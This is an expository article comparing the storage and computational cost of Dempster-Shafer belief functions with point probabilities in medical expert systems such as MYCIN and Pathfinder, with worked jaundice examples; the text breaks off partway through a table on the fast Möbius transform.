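# The computational cost of Dempster-Shafer belief functions compared with point probabilities in expert systems

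## Belief on sets and probability on single hypotheses

Dempster-Shafer theory generalises probability theory for reasoning from uncertain evidence. A probability distribution divides belief among single hypotheses, while Dempster-Shafer theory also lets a reasoner commit belief to a group of hypotheses without dividing it among the members. This requires more computation, because the possible groups far outnumber the hypotheses. The extra computation began to matter in practice in the 1980s, when the builders of expert systems were looking for a sound way to handle uncertainty.

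An expert system is a program that gives advice in a narrow field, such as the diagnosis of infections, using knowledge supplied by specialists. A rule-based system stores this knowledge as if-then rules, such as "if the organism has a certain stain and a certain shape, then it is probably *Pseudomonas*". The program can reason in chains by using the conclusion of one rule as a premise of the next. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on bacterial infections. Few medical rules hold without exception, so each rule carries a number for how strongly its premises support its conclusion. The program then needs a way to combine these numbers when several rules bear on the same question. MYCIN used its own scale, the certainty factor. *Computational Methods for A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (Barnett, 1981) describes such schemes as a fallback for when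 the easily formalised knowledge of a field runs out, as it usually did in the expert systems of the time.

### Origins

Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, worked out the mathematics in a series of articles in the 1960s. The statistician R. A. Fisher had argued that data can sometimes yield probabilities for an unknown quantity without prior probabilities. Dempster developed this idea into pairs of numbers, which he called upper and lower probabilities, and proposed a rule for combining pairs from independent observations. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls taking Dempster's course in the spring of 1971 and then wondering why the same calculus should not apply to non-statistical evidence. In his doctoral dissertation, Shafer renamed the lower probabilities "degrees of belief", and he published his book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976.

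Parts of the theory are much older. In 1699 George Hooper published a rule for two independent witnesses who report the same event. If they are reliable with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the rule gives the event a degree of belief of 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), as Dempster's rule does. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, a 1984 book chapter by Gordon and Shortliffe, traces the version of Dempster's rule for two competing hypotheses to a 1764 work by Johann Heinrich Lambert.

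Artificial intelligence researchers took up the theory in 1981, when three papers from California recommended it at a conference in Vancouver. One of them, by Barnett, introduced the name "Dempster-Shafer". Dempster and Shafer credit Barnett with the name in their foreword to Yager and Liu's *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2007).

### Frames, masses and belief

Reasoning starts from a frame of discernment, or frame for short: a finite list of n hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The usual symbol is Θ. Gordon and Shortliffe's example is a patient with cholestatic jaundice, a yellowing that comes from poor bile flow. Their frame has four possible causes, hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstone and pancreatic cancer:

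Θ = {hep, cirr, gall, pan}

They simplified, since jaundice has more causes than these. The frame also leaves out a patient who has two of the diseases at once.

Any subset of the frame is a hypothesis in a wider sense. The subset {hep, cirr} means "hepatitis or cirrhosis", which in the example is intrahepatic cholestasis, a problem inside the liver. The subset {gall, pan} is extrahepatic cholestasis, a problem outside the liver. A subset with one member is called a singleton.

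Point probabilities are one number p(h) for each single hypothesis, none negative, with a sum of 1. The probability of any subset follows by addition:

P(A) = Σ p(h), over all h in A

A mass function m instead gives a number to every non-empty subset, again with none negative and a sum of 1:

m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, over all A ⊆ Θ

Older texts call the mass function m a basic probability assignment. m(A) is the share of belief that the evidence assigns to A as a whole and not to any smaller subset of A. A subset with mass greater than zero is a focal set. Barnett suggests picturing m(A) as an amount of probability that must stay inside A but can move freely within it.

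Three further functions summarise the masses:

- Belief: Bel(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊆ A. In Barnett's picture, this is the mass that cannot leave A.
- Plausibility: Pl(A) = Σ m(B), over all B that overlap A. This is the mass that could move into A, and it equals 1 minus the belief in everything outside A.
- Commonality: Q(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊇ A. This is the mass that could move to any point of A.

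Suppose the only evidence is a finding that supports intrahepatic cholestasis to degree 0.6. Then m({hep, cirr}) = 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 goes to the whole frame. The belief in {hep, cirr} is 0.6 and its plausibility is 1, because no evidence counts against it. Hepatitis alone has belief 0 and plausibility 1, while gallstone has belief 0 and plausibility 0.4. The commonality of {hep, gall} is also 0.4, since the whole frame is the only focal set that contains both diseases.

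Any one of the four functions determines the other three. For instance, the mass on {hep, cirr} is Bel({hep, cirr}) minus both Bel({hep}) and Bel({cirr}). Larger sets need longer sums with alternating additions and subtractions.

Probability is the special case in which every focal set is a singleton. No mass can then move, so belief and plausibility coincide:

Bel(A) = Pl(A) = Σ m({h}), over all h in A

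This is the addition rule for point probabilities, with m({h}) in place of p(h). Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, calls such mass functions Bayesian and shows that they correspond exactly to the probability distributions on the frame.

### What mass on a set is for

Diagnostic evidence often points to a category of causes. Gordon and Shortliffe give the example of a smear that shows gram-negative organisms, a large class of bacteria that react alike to a stain. The smear narrows the possible causes to that class but doesn't show which member is responsible. A belief function represents this by assigning mass to the class as a whole, without dividing it among the members.

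Denœux uses a murder case with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary, to show where the numbers might come from. A short-sighted witness, who is drunk 20% of the time, saw the murderer and can report only that it was a man. If the witness was sober, the murderer is Peter or John, and if the witness was drunk, the testimony is worthless, so m({Peter, John}) = 0.8 and m(Θ) = 0.2. The 0.2 is the chance that the testimony has no bearing on the case, not evidence for Mary. A mass function like this, with one focal set besides the whole frame, is called a simple support function.

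On this reading, Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence establishes A, not the probability that A is true. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, calls such numbers probabilities of provability and doubts that a diagnostician wants them. Someone repairing a circuit normally needs to know how likely a component is to be faulty, more than how likely the evidence is to prove it faulty.

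Mass on sets also separates ignorance from equal probability. A doctor who knows nothing about the cause of the jaundice puts mass 1 on the whole frame, so every disease has belief 0 and plausibility 1. With point probabilities, the doctor might assign 0.25 to each disease, but so should a doctor who has seen hundreds of such patients and found the four causes equally common. Equal probabilities also depend on how the causes are listed. With four causes, intrahepatic cholestasis gets 0.5. If the doctor splits pancreatic cancer into two types and spreads belief evenly again, it drops to 0.4, although nobody has learned anything about the patient. Denœux makes a similar point with a mixture of wine and water in which the ratio of wine to water lies between 1/3 and 3. The probability that this ratio is at most 2 is 5/8 if belief is spread evenly over it, but 15/16 if belief is spread evenly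 over the ratio of water to wine.

These arguments are against using equal probabilities to represent ignorance, not against probability in general. Barnett, who wanted expert systems to adopt the new theory, wrote that he knew of no method that worked as well as Bayesian statistics for someone who has the necessary information.

Belief functions cannot express every kind of partial knowledge either. Pearl gives a counterexample with three mutually exclusive events, one of which must happen, and each of which has a probability somewhere between 0 and 1/2. To match those limits, each event would need belief 0 and plausibility 1/2, so each pair of events would need mass 1/2. The masses of the three pairs would then add up to 1.5, but the total mass must be 1.

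### Dempster's rule

A body of evidence is one independent item of evidence, with one mass function to represent it. Dempster's rule combines two of them. It multiplies each mass in the first by each mass in the second and assigns the product to the intersection of the two sets. Some of these intersections may be empty. The product mass that falls on the empty set is the conflict, κ, and the rule removes it and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again:

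(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = K × Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∩ C = A, for non-empty A

κ = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅

K = 1 / (1 − κ)

If κ = 1, the two bodies of evidence contradict each other completely and the rule gives no answer.

The murder story shows why one would multiply and rescale. Suppose the police also find a blond hair, and that John and Mary are blond. The hair is informative only if someone had cleaned the room before the crime, which has a 60% chance. The witness's sobriety and the cleaning of the room are independent, so the chance that both clues are good is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and in that case the murderer must be John. If only Mary is blond, a sober witness and a clean room would together imply that the murderer is both a man and Mary. Since this is impossible, we remove its 0.48 and divide the probabilities of the other possibilities by the remaining 0.52,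 which is ordinary conditioning on the fact that the clues cannot both be good.

The multiplication assumes that the bodies of evidence are independent, or in Shafer's words, that "their uncertainties were distinct". If both clues had come from the same drunk witness, the product 0.48 would not be justified. When the assumption holds, combining the evidence in any order gives the same result.

This section defines commonality because Dempster's rule combines commonalities by multiplying them. For every non-empty set A, the combined Q(A) equals K × Q₁(A) × Q₂(A).

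### The jaundice case in full

Gordon and Shortliffe's patient has three findings. The first supports {hep, cirr} to degree 0.6. The second counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, which is the same as supporting {cirr, gall, pan} to degree 0.7. The third supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. Each finding gives a simple support function, which assigns the remaining mass to Θ.

The table below combines the first two findings. Each cell holds the intersection of its row and column sets and the product of their masses.

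| | {cirr, gall, pan} 0.7 | Θ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **{hep, cirr} 0.6** | {cirr} 0.42 | {hep, cirr} 0.18 |
| **Θ 0.4** | {cirr, gall, pan} 0.28 | Θ 0.12 |

No cell is empty, so there is no conflict and the masses don't need rescaling. Cirrhosis now has a mass of 0.42 because it is the only disease compatible with both findings, although neither finding singled it out. The belief in {hep, cirr} is still 0.18 + 0.42 = 0.60, and the belief in {cirr, gall, pan} is still 0.28 + 0.42 = 0.70.

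The third finding supports the disease that the second finding was evidence against. In the next table, the rows are the third finding's two focal sets and the columns are the four sets from the previous step.

| | {cirr} 0.42 | {hep, cirr} 0.18 | {cirr, gall, pan} 0.28 | Θ 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **{hep} 0.8** | ∅ 0.336 | {hep} 0.144 | ∅ 0.224 | {hep} 0.096 |
| **Θ 0.2** | {cirr} 0.084 | {hep, cirr} 0.036 | {cirr, gall, pan} 0.056 | Θ 0.024 |

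Two cells are empty, and the conflict is 0.336 + 0.224 = 0.56. More than half of the product mass disappears, and the rule divides what survives by 0.44:

| Focal set | Calculation | Final mass |
|---|---|---|
| {hep} | (0.144 + 0.096) / 0.44 | 0.545 |
| {cirr} | 0.084 / 0.44 | 0.191 |
| {hep, cirr} | 0.036 / 0.44 | 0.082 |
| {cirr, gall, pan} | 0.056 / 0.44 | 0.127 |
| Θ | 0.024 / 0.44 | 0.055 |

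Hepatitis ends with belief 0.545 and plausibility 0.682. Its plausibility is higher because the masses on {hep, cirr} and on Θ could still move to it. Cirrhosis has belief 0.191 and plausibility 0.455. Gallstone and pancreatic cancer each have belief 0 and plausibility 0.182, so the evidence does not directly support either but does not rule them out.

### The same findings in Bayesian terms

Gordon and Shortliffe are a little unfair to say that a Bayesian who hears of support of 0.6 for {hep, cirr} would assign the other 0.4 to {gall, pan}, because a Bayesian need not read the 0.6 as a probability of disease. Bayes' theorem starts from each hypothesis's prior, which is its probability before the finding. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the finding if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

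Pearl shows how to get likelihoods out of a mass function. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the total mass on the sets that contain it:

λ(h) = Σ m(A), over all A that contain h

Support of degree p for a set B then becomes a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p) in favour of B. The first finding favours {hep, cirr} over the other two diseases by 1/0.4, or 2.5 to 1. The third favours hepatitis over each of the other diseases by 5 to 1. If the findings are independent given the disease, their likelihoods multiply.

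The Bayesian has to add a prior. The last two columns of the table below use different priors. The first gives each disease 0.25. The second is made up to illustrate a clinic where gallstones are common. It gives 0.1 to hepatitis, 0.1 to cirrhosis, 0.6 to gallstone and 0.2 to pancreatic cancer.

| Disease | Finding 1 | Finding 2 | Finding 3 | Product | Result, equal prior | Result, gallstone clinic |
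|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hep | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.455 | 0.263 |
| cirr | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.303 | 0.175 |
| gall | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.121 | 0.421 |
| pan | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.121 | 0.140 |

With equal priors, hepatitis ranks first, as it did under Dempster's rule. With the gallstone clinic's priors, gallstone ranks first on the same three findings. The ranking depends heavily on the prior, and a doctor who has no idea how common the four diseases are has no good way to choose a prior.

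The equal-prior figure for hepatitis, 0.455, is also lower than the belief of 0.545 that Dempster's rule produced, so it falls outside the interval between belief and plausibility. This happens because an equal prior is itself a body of evidence, with a mass of 0.75 on diseases other than hepatitis. Combining it with the three findings by Dempster's rule gives exactly the Bayesian result. Total ignorance would be mass 1 on Θ, which changes nothing when combined with the findings. Representing ignorance as equal probability therefore lowers the figure for hepatitis, the leading diagnosis, by nine percentage points.

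In this treatment, evidence about a set of hypotheses needs no special formalism. Gordon and Shortliffe objected in a later article, from 1985, that probability theory does not accommodate such evidence. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019), the online edition of David Heckerman's 1990 thesis, answers that a finding that bears only on a set is equally probable under each of the set's members, so it leaves their relative odds unchanged. In the table, every finding is equally probable under gallstone and pancreatic cancer, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 1 to 1 under the first prior and 3 to 1 under the second.

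Translating mass functions into likelihoods discards information about sets of hypotheses. Suppose one body of evidence puts half its mass on {hep, cirr} and half on {gall, pan}, while another puts half on {hep, gall} and half on {cirr, pan}. Both give every disease a likelihood of 0.5, but the belief in {hep, cirr} is 0.5 in the first case and 0 in the second. Pearl grants that this structure exists but questions where it would be used, because it disappears once the evidence is combined with a prior. A Bayesian body of evidence puts mass only on single hypotheses, and the intersection of any set with a singleton is either that singleton or empty, so combining with even one such body leaves mass only on single hypotheses. Pearl does think mass functions are a natural way for an expert to state how strong a finding is as evidence, before a program converts the statement into likelihoods.

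That argument is strong where a prior is available, as it would be in a hospital with good records of its jaundice patients. It is much weaker for a doctor with no such records, who would have to invent a prior to use Bayes' theorem.

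## How many numbers each representation needs

A doctor who gives point probabilities to the four causes of jaundice needs to choose only three numbers, because the four probabilities must sum to 1. In general, a distribution over n hypotheses has n − 1 free numbers.

A mass function on the same frame can assign belief to any non-empty subset of the hypotheses. Each hypothesis is either in a subset or out of it, so n hypotheses have 2^n subsets. The empty set always has mass 0, which leaves 2^n − 1 subsets that can have mass. A mass function is mathematically a probability distribution over these subsets, so the masses sum to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. It therefore has 2^n − 2 free numbers, or 14 for the jaundice frame, compared with n − 1 for point probabilities. Voorbraak (1988), in *A computationally efficient approximation of Dempster-Shafer theory*, names this as one cause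 of the theory's computational complexity.

The table below gives the counts for frames of five sizes. Its memory figures are based on 8 bytes per number, the usual size for double precision.

| Hypotheses | Free numbers, distribution | Memory | Free numbers, general mass function | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 24 bytes | 14 | 112 bytes |
| 10 | 9 | 72 bytes | 1,022 | 8.2 kilobytes |
| 20 | 19 | 152 bytes | 1,048,574 | 8.4 megabytes |
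| 51 | 50 | 400 bytes | about 2.25 × 10^15 | 18 petabytes |
| 600 | 599 | 4.8 kilobytes | about 4.15 × 10^180 | about 3.3 × 10^181 bytes |

Each extra hypothesis adds one number to a probability distribution but doubles the size of a mass function. A present-day laptop can easily store a mass function over 20 hypotheses, but one over 51 would fill 18,000 one-terabyte drives. Pathfinder, an expert system for lymph node disease, has 51 diagnoses, which Heckerman (2013) lists in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* as 24 benign diseases, 9 Hodgkin's lymphomas and 18 non-Hodgkin's lymphomas. INTERNIST, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine, covers about 600 diseases.

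### Why values for single hypotheses are not enough

A distribution needs so few numbers because probabilities are additive, so those of the single hypotheses fix all the rest. For belief functions, addition gives only a lower limit:

Bel(A ∪ B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B), for A and B with no common member

For disjoint sets A and B, the belief in A ∪ B exceeds the sum of the beliefs in A and B by the mass on sets that lie inside A ∪ B and overlap both. After all three jaundice findings, hepatitis has belief 0.545 and cirrhosis has belief 0.191, which add up to 0.736. The belief in {hep, cirr} is 0.818. The extra 0.082 is the mass on the pair itself, which can't be calculated from the two singleton beliefs.

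Knowing the plausibilities of the singletons as well still doesn't determine the whole belief function. The two bodies of evidence that gave every disease a likelihood of 0.5 show this. If a, b, c and d stand for hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstone and pancreatic cancer, m₁ puts 0.5 on each of {a, b} and {c, d}, and m₂ puts 0.5 on each of {a, c} and {b, d}.

| Subset | Bel and Pl under m₁ | Bel and Pl under m₂ |
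|---|---|---|
| Any single hypothesis | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| {a, b} | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| {a, c} | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Any three hypotheses | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 |

The two mass functions differ only on pairs, but this could matter in practice. If one drug treats a and b and another treats c and d, then m₁ gives each drug a support of 0.5, while m₂ gives each a support of 0.

In a general belief function over n hypotheses, none of the 2^n − 2 beliefs in subsets other than the empty set and the whole frame can be calculated from the others. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* (2020) uses, for another purpose, an example that puts equal mass on every non-empty subset. With four hypotheses, each of these subsets has mass 1/15. Raising the masses on {a, b} and the whole frame by 0.01, and lowering the masses on {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} by 0.01, keeps the total at 1 and leaves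 no mass negative. This change raises the belief in {a, b} by 0.01 and leaves every other belief unchanged. A similar adjustment works for any subset except the empty set and the whole frame, and for any n.

Storing beliefs, plausibilities or commonalities instead of masses does not reduce the number of values needed, since all four functions carry the same information. Denœux notes that the beliefs in all subsets other than the empty set and the whole frame give 2^n − 2 equations for the 2^n − 2 free masses.

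Some other representations need even more numbers. A belief function sets a lower limit on the probability of every subset, and many probability distributions may satisfy those limits. All of them are mixtures of the extreme distributions, so listing the extreme ones is enough to describe the whole set. *Information Fusion on Belief Networks* counts these for the equal-mass example. Each ordering of the hypotheses gives an extreme distribution, which assigns as much mass as possible to the first hypothesis, then as much of the remainder as possible to the next, and so on. With 20 hypotheses, there are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, extreme distributions, compared with 1,048,575 values in the mass function.

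A belief function needs far fewer numbers if we rule out most subsets in advance. Sulc (2026), in *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, describes an image classifier that puts mass only on single classes and on the whole frame. With ten classes, it has 11 masses instead of 1,023. The singleton beliefs determine the whole mass function, because the mass on the whole frame is 1 minus their sum. Such a mass function therefore has n free numbers, one more than a probability distribution. It can express much less than a general mass function, because belief and plausibility differ by the same amount for every class and no mass can go to a pair such as "cat or dog". Sulc does not claim that these are general belief functions.

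### What a program has to store

Dempster-Shafer theory defines a value for every subset, but a program can leave out the zeros. For the first jaundice finding, only two values are above zero.

The simplest way to store a mass function is a table with one slot for every subset of the hypotheses. Denœux orders the slots by giving each subset a binary number, in which each digit stands for one hypothesis and is 1 if the subset contains it. If the last digit stands for hepatitis and the one before it for cirrhosis, then {hep, cirr} is 0011, or 3, and the whole frame is 1111, or 15. The table has 16 slots regardless of the evidence, and the first jaundice finding uses only two.

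A belief function can also be stored as a list of its focal sets and their masses, with nothing stored for the other subsets. *Controling the number of focal elements* (2013) assumes a structure of this kind. A subset of Pathfinder's 51 diseases can be encoded as a 51-bit number, which fits into 8 bytes, and its mass takes another 8. A simple support function with two focal sets therefore takes 32 bytes as a list, compared with 18 petabytes as a full table. The list loses no information, because the belief in any set is the sum of the masses on the focal sets inside it.

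Moral and de Campos (2013), in *Partially Specified Belief Functions*, similarly prove that if we know which sets are focal and the belief in each, we can calculate the belief in every other subset. They add that there are usually few focal sets. *Faithful Approximations of Belief Functions* (2013) notes that the complexity of most algorithms is polynomial in the number of focal sets, so this number can matter more in practice than the size of the frame.

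The number of focal sets tends to grow as evidence comes in, however. *Implementing general belief function framework with a practical codification for low complexity* (2008) also reports that mass functions in applications start with few focal sets. But if every body of evidence leaves some mass on the whole frame, combining them cannot reduce the number, because intersecting a focal set with the whole frame leaves it unchanged.

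Combining a belief function with a simple support function can at most double the number of focal sets, since each old set may remain and may also produce one new intersection. The jaundice case went from two focal sets to four and then to five rather than eight, because several intersections at the last step were empty or coincided. Twenty such findings about Pathfinder's diseases could produce at most 2^20 focal sets, or about a million. At 16 bytes each, they would fit in 17 megabytes.

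With n hypotheses, n findings can make every non-empty subset focal. Suppose each finding counts against a different hypothesis to degree 0.5. The finding against hypothesis a, for example, puts 0.5 on the set of all the other hypotheses and 0.5 on the whole frame. When Dempster's rule combines the findings, each one either removes its hypothesis or leaves it in. This gives 2^n combinations, each with mass 0.5^n and each leaving a different subset. One combination removes all the hypotheses, and its mass is the conflict. After rescaling, every non-empty subset has the same mass, 1/(2^n − 1). With four hypotheses, each mass is 1/16 before rescaling and 1/15 afterwards.

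A list of focal sets is useless here. For 51 diseases it would have more than 2 × 10^15 entries, and since each entry also has to identify its set, it would take twice as much memory as the full table. Yet 51 numbers describe the result completely. If sᵢ is the degree of support against hypothesis hᵢ, then for every non-empty set A:

m(A) = K × Π sᵢ (over all hᵢ outside A) × Π (1 − sᵢ) (over all hᵢ in A)

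K = 1 / (1 − Π sᵢ), with the product over all n hypotheses

A program could keep the 51 degrees of support in 408 bytes and calculate any mass when someone asks for it. Beliefs are just as easy:

Bel(A) = K × (Π sᵢ over all hᵢ outside A − Π sᵢ over all n hypotheses)

In the four-hypothesis example, the belief in {a, b} is (0.25 − 0.0625)/(1 − 0.0625) = 0.2. The three masses of 1/15 on {a}, {b} and {a, b} also add up to 0.2.

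*Approximations for Decision Making in the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (2013) states that a mass function can have up to 2^n focal sets, and that all of them must be represented explicitly to keep the complete information. This is true of an arbitrary mass function, whose values may have no pattern, but not of the coin-toss example or of many other mass functions that come from combining simple evidence. A program can always store the findings uncombined. For k simple support functions, it then needs k sets and k numbers, however many focal sets their combination would have. Calculating a belief from the uncombined findings is quick for evidence against single hypotheses, but no polynomial-time method is known for evidence about arbitrary sets.

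A neural network that produces masses directly needs an output for every set that might receive mass, so its designers have to choose those sets beforehand. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes a classifier with an output for each class and for a fixed number of larger sets. With 100 classes and 200 larger sets, it has 300 outputs, whereas covering every subset would need about 1.3 × 10^30. The smaller version often performed better than one with all the subsets, because too many focal sets made learning harder. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses all non-empty subsets by default but allows a limited selection so the method can scale to more classes.

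### What an expert has to supply

The builders of expert systems had to get their numbers from specialists, who could not have answered 2^51 questions. Gordon and Shortliffe's proposal did not require this, because it reused the certainty factors that MYCIN's rules already had. Each rule would give a simple support function for or against its conclusion, which would still take only one number.

Pathfinder's developers first used a method loosely based on Dempster-Shafer theory. They gave each disease its own frame with two members, the disease and its absence. For each observation, they assigned some mass to the disease and the rest to the whole two-member frame. This took one number per disease, so an observation needed at most 51 numbers, compared with the roughly 2^51 that a single frame of all 51 diseases could require. Because the frames were separate, the method did not account for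 the fact that the diseases exclude one another. Evidence for one disease did not reduce the belief in any other, and the beliefs rarely added up to 1.

Heckerman reports that the expert had supplied two numbers for every pair of a disease and an observation. The evoking strength described how strongly the observation suggests the disease, and the frequency described how often the disease produces the observation. The developers used the evoking strengths as masses and ignored the frequencies, but the expert kept insisting that the frequencies were much more reliable. The developers then replaced the evoking strengths with new ones calculated from the frequencies and the prior probabilities of the diseases.

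After this change, the method needed exactly the same judgements as Bayes' theorem, so belief functions did not add to the expert's workload. Pathfinder had more than 130 features, such as patterns visible under a microscope. Even if each feature had only two possible values, 51 diseases would require more than 6,600 frequencies, plus 50 priors.

Pathfinder's masses all concerned single diseases, though. If an expert wants to state beliefs about groups of diseases, someone has to decide how to treat the groups the expert never mentions, a problem that Moral and de Campos take up. One existing solution was to choose the least specific belief function that fits the expert's statements, which keeps the mass on the largest possible sets. Suppose an expert considering three hypotheses gives belief 0.6 to {a, b} and 0.7 to {b, c}. These add up to 1.3, so at least 0.3 of the mass has to be on {b},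 the overlap of the two sets. The least specific solution puts 0.3 on {b}, 0.3 on {a, b} and 0.4 on {b, c}, so the expert's two statements determine the whole function.

In general, finding this solution means solving a linear programming problem with 2^n unknowns, even when the expert has said very little. Moral and de Campos reduce this number by showing that the least specific solution needs mass only on the sets that the expert mentioned, their intersections and the whole frame. After k statements there are at most 2^k such sets, whatever the size of the frame.

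The solution isn't always unique, and it can depend on how finely the hypotheses are divided. If the expert gives belief 0.5 to each of the three pairs from {a, b, c}, three answers tie as the least specific. One of them puts 0.5 on {c} and 0.5 on {a, b}. If we split c into two versions without changing what the expert believes, only that answer is still the least specific. Assigning equal probabilities also gives results that depend on how the hypotheses are divided. Filling in the gaps therefore saves the expert work but adds assumptions the expert did not state.

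Statistics may not supply the missing numbers either. *Experiments Using Belief Functions and Weights of Evidence incorporating Statistical Data* (2013) reports an attempt to set masses for 40 symptoms of liver disease. The researchers could not readily tell from how often a symptom occurs how much mass to assign to one disease and how much to a larger set that contains it. The values would have been easy to assign if some range of a measurement had separated the diseases well, but plots of the 40 symptoms showed no such range. The researchers could have divided the measurements into finer ranges, but they kept the experts' ranges because the computation was already so heavy.

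### When several things can be true at once

So far each frame has been a list of diseases, exactly one of which was present. Many problems involve several questions, such as whether a patient smokes, has a fever and has an infection. With k yes-or-no variables, the frame has to contain every combination of answers, so it has 2^k members. A joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination, has 2^k − 1 free numbers, while a general mass function has 2^(2^k) − 2.

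| Yes-or-no variables | Members of the frame | Free numbers, joint distribution | Free numbers, general mass function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 254 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 4,294,967,294 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |
| 34 | about 1.7 × 10^10 | about 1.7 × 10^10 | a number with about 5 billion digits |

Variables with more than two values require even more numbers. *Independence, Conditionality and Structure of Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2017) gives the example of three variables with four values each. The frame has 64 members, so a probability distribution has 63 free numbers, while a mass function can have 2^64 − 1 focal sets, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

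Full tables of probabilities also take up a lot of space. *A framework for general discrete probability calculations* (2026) describes software that works with such tables and notes that 34 yes-or-no statements already require more than 100 gigabytes. Users can shrink the table by entering logical constraints that rule out some combinations.

The same growth affects classifiers that can attach several labels to one item. *Naive Bayes Classification for Subset Selection* (2017) considers a purely probabilistic method that treats each set of labels as a separate class. With 100 labels and 10 measured features, this method would have to store about 10^31 values. In a multi-label classifier, the set {hepatitis, gallstone} means that the patient has both diseases, whereas in a belief function over exclusive diseases it means that the patient has one or the other. The number of sets is the same,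 though. A probability distribution over all combinations of n diseases that can coexist has 2^n − 1 free numbers, one more than a mass function over n mutually exclusive diseases.

Probabilistic expert systems needed relatively few numbers because their builders assumed that many variables were independent. A full joint distribution for Pathfinder would have needed about 7 × 10^40 free numbers, even with only 130 features and two values for each. The expert needed to supply fewer than 7,000 because the program treated the features as independent of one another once the disease was known.

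Gordon and Shortliffe considered the problem of coexisting diseases in INTERNIST. A patient could have several of its 600 diseases at once, so the diseases did not form a frame. One solution is to treat every combination of diseases as a hypothesis. The frame then has 2^600 members and 2^(2^600) subsets, a prospect they called "harrowing". The number of subsets has more than 10^180 digits.

A joint distribution over the same frame would also be too large for any computer to store, with 2^600 − 1 free numbers, or about 4 × 10^180. Comparing 2^(2^600) masses with 599 probabilities would be unfair, because the figure of 599 applies only when each patient has exactly one disease.

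Gordon and Shortliffe add that the computations may still be manageable if the evidence concerns only a few of the subsets. This limits the number of focal sets, but on a frame this large even one focal set can have too many elements to list. "The patient has hepatitis" is true in half of all the combinations, or 2^599 of them, so a program would have to work with a short description of the set, such as the sentence itself.

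They preferred to divide the diseases into groups of mutually exclusive diseases and give each group its own frame. INTERNIST-1 already separated its candidate diagnoses this way before comparing them. If the 600 diseases fell into 60 groups of ten, general mass functions for all the groups would need 61,320 free numbers in total, and probability distributions would need 540. Both would fit easily into memory, but neither would represent any connection between diseases in different groups.

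## The cost of combining evidence

A computer that can easily store two mass functions may still take a long time to combine them. Dempster's rule pairs every set in the first with every set in the second, so a program that applies it directly to two full tables needs 2^n × 2^n, or 4^n, multiplications. For 20 hypotheses, each table takes only 8.4 megabytes, but combining them takes about 1.1 × 10^12 multiplications and almost as many additions. Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's prior by one likelihood, so it needs 20 multiplications.

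A program can avoid much of this work by converting both mass functions to commonalities, multiplying them, and converting the result back to masses. This works because Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities set by set. For n hypotheses, the multiplication takes only 2^n operations, or about a million when n is 20, so most of the computation is in the conversions.

The obvious conversion method computes each set's commonality separately, by adding up the masses of all the sets that contain it. With n hypotheses, this takes 3^n − 2^n additions, or about 3.5 billion for 20 hypotheses. The 3^n term is the number of pairs of a set and a set that contains it, since each hypothesis can be in both, in the larger one only, or in neither.

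In *Computational Aspects of the Möbius Transform* (2013, first appeared in 1990), Kennes and Smets call the heavy computation "a major obstacle" to using Dempster-Shafer theory in expert systems. They present a much quicker conversion, the fast Möbius transform, which needs n × 2^(n−1) additions for n hypotheses, or about 10.5 million for 20.

The table below compares the methods for one combination on a frame of 20 hypotheses. It leaves out the final rescaling. The times are estimates that assume a billion operations per second.

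| Method | Multiplications | Additions and subtractions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule on full tables | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 37 minutes |
| Commonalities, separate sums | 1.0 million | 10.5 billion | 10 seconds |
| Commonalities, fast Möbius transform | 1.0 million | 31.5 million | 0.03 seconds |
| Bayesian updating | 20 | 0 | 0.00000002 seconds |

Kennes and Smets's own comparison also includes the plausibility of every set. The fast method needs about 35,000 times fewer additions than the direct one for 20 hypotheses, but only about five times fewer for five. By contrast, *Complexity of hierarchical trees in evidence theory* (1994) proposes a data structure that lowers the worst-case bound for n hypotheses from 2^(2n) to 2^(2n−2), a quarter of the direct cost. At that bound, 20 hypotheses would still take about 2.7 × 10^11 operations.

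The number of operations in the fast transform is still exponential in n. The transform can handle about 35 hypotheses with the number of operations the direct method needs for 20, but a single table for 35 hypotheses takes 275 gigabytes. For Pathfinder's 51 diseases, one conversion would need about 5.7 × 10^16 additions, or almost two years at a billion per second.

### The fast Möbius transform on three hypotheses

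The transform starts from a table of masses and goes through the hypotheses one at a time. For hypothesis a, it takes each set without a and adds to its value the current value of the same set with a included. It then does the same for b and c.

Suppose m₁ puts 0.2 on {a}, 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.1 on {b, c} and 0.4 on the whole frame {a, b, c}. The last column of the table gives the commonalities.

| Set | Mass m₁ | After the pass for a | After the pass for b | After the pass for c |
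|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
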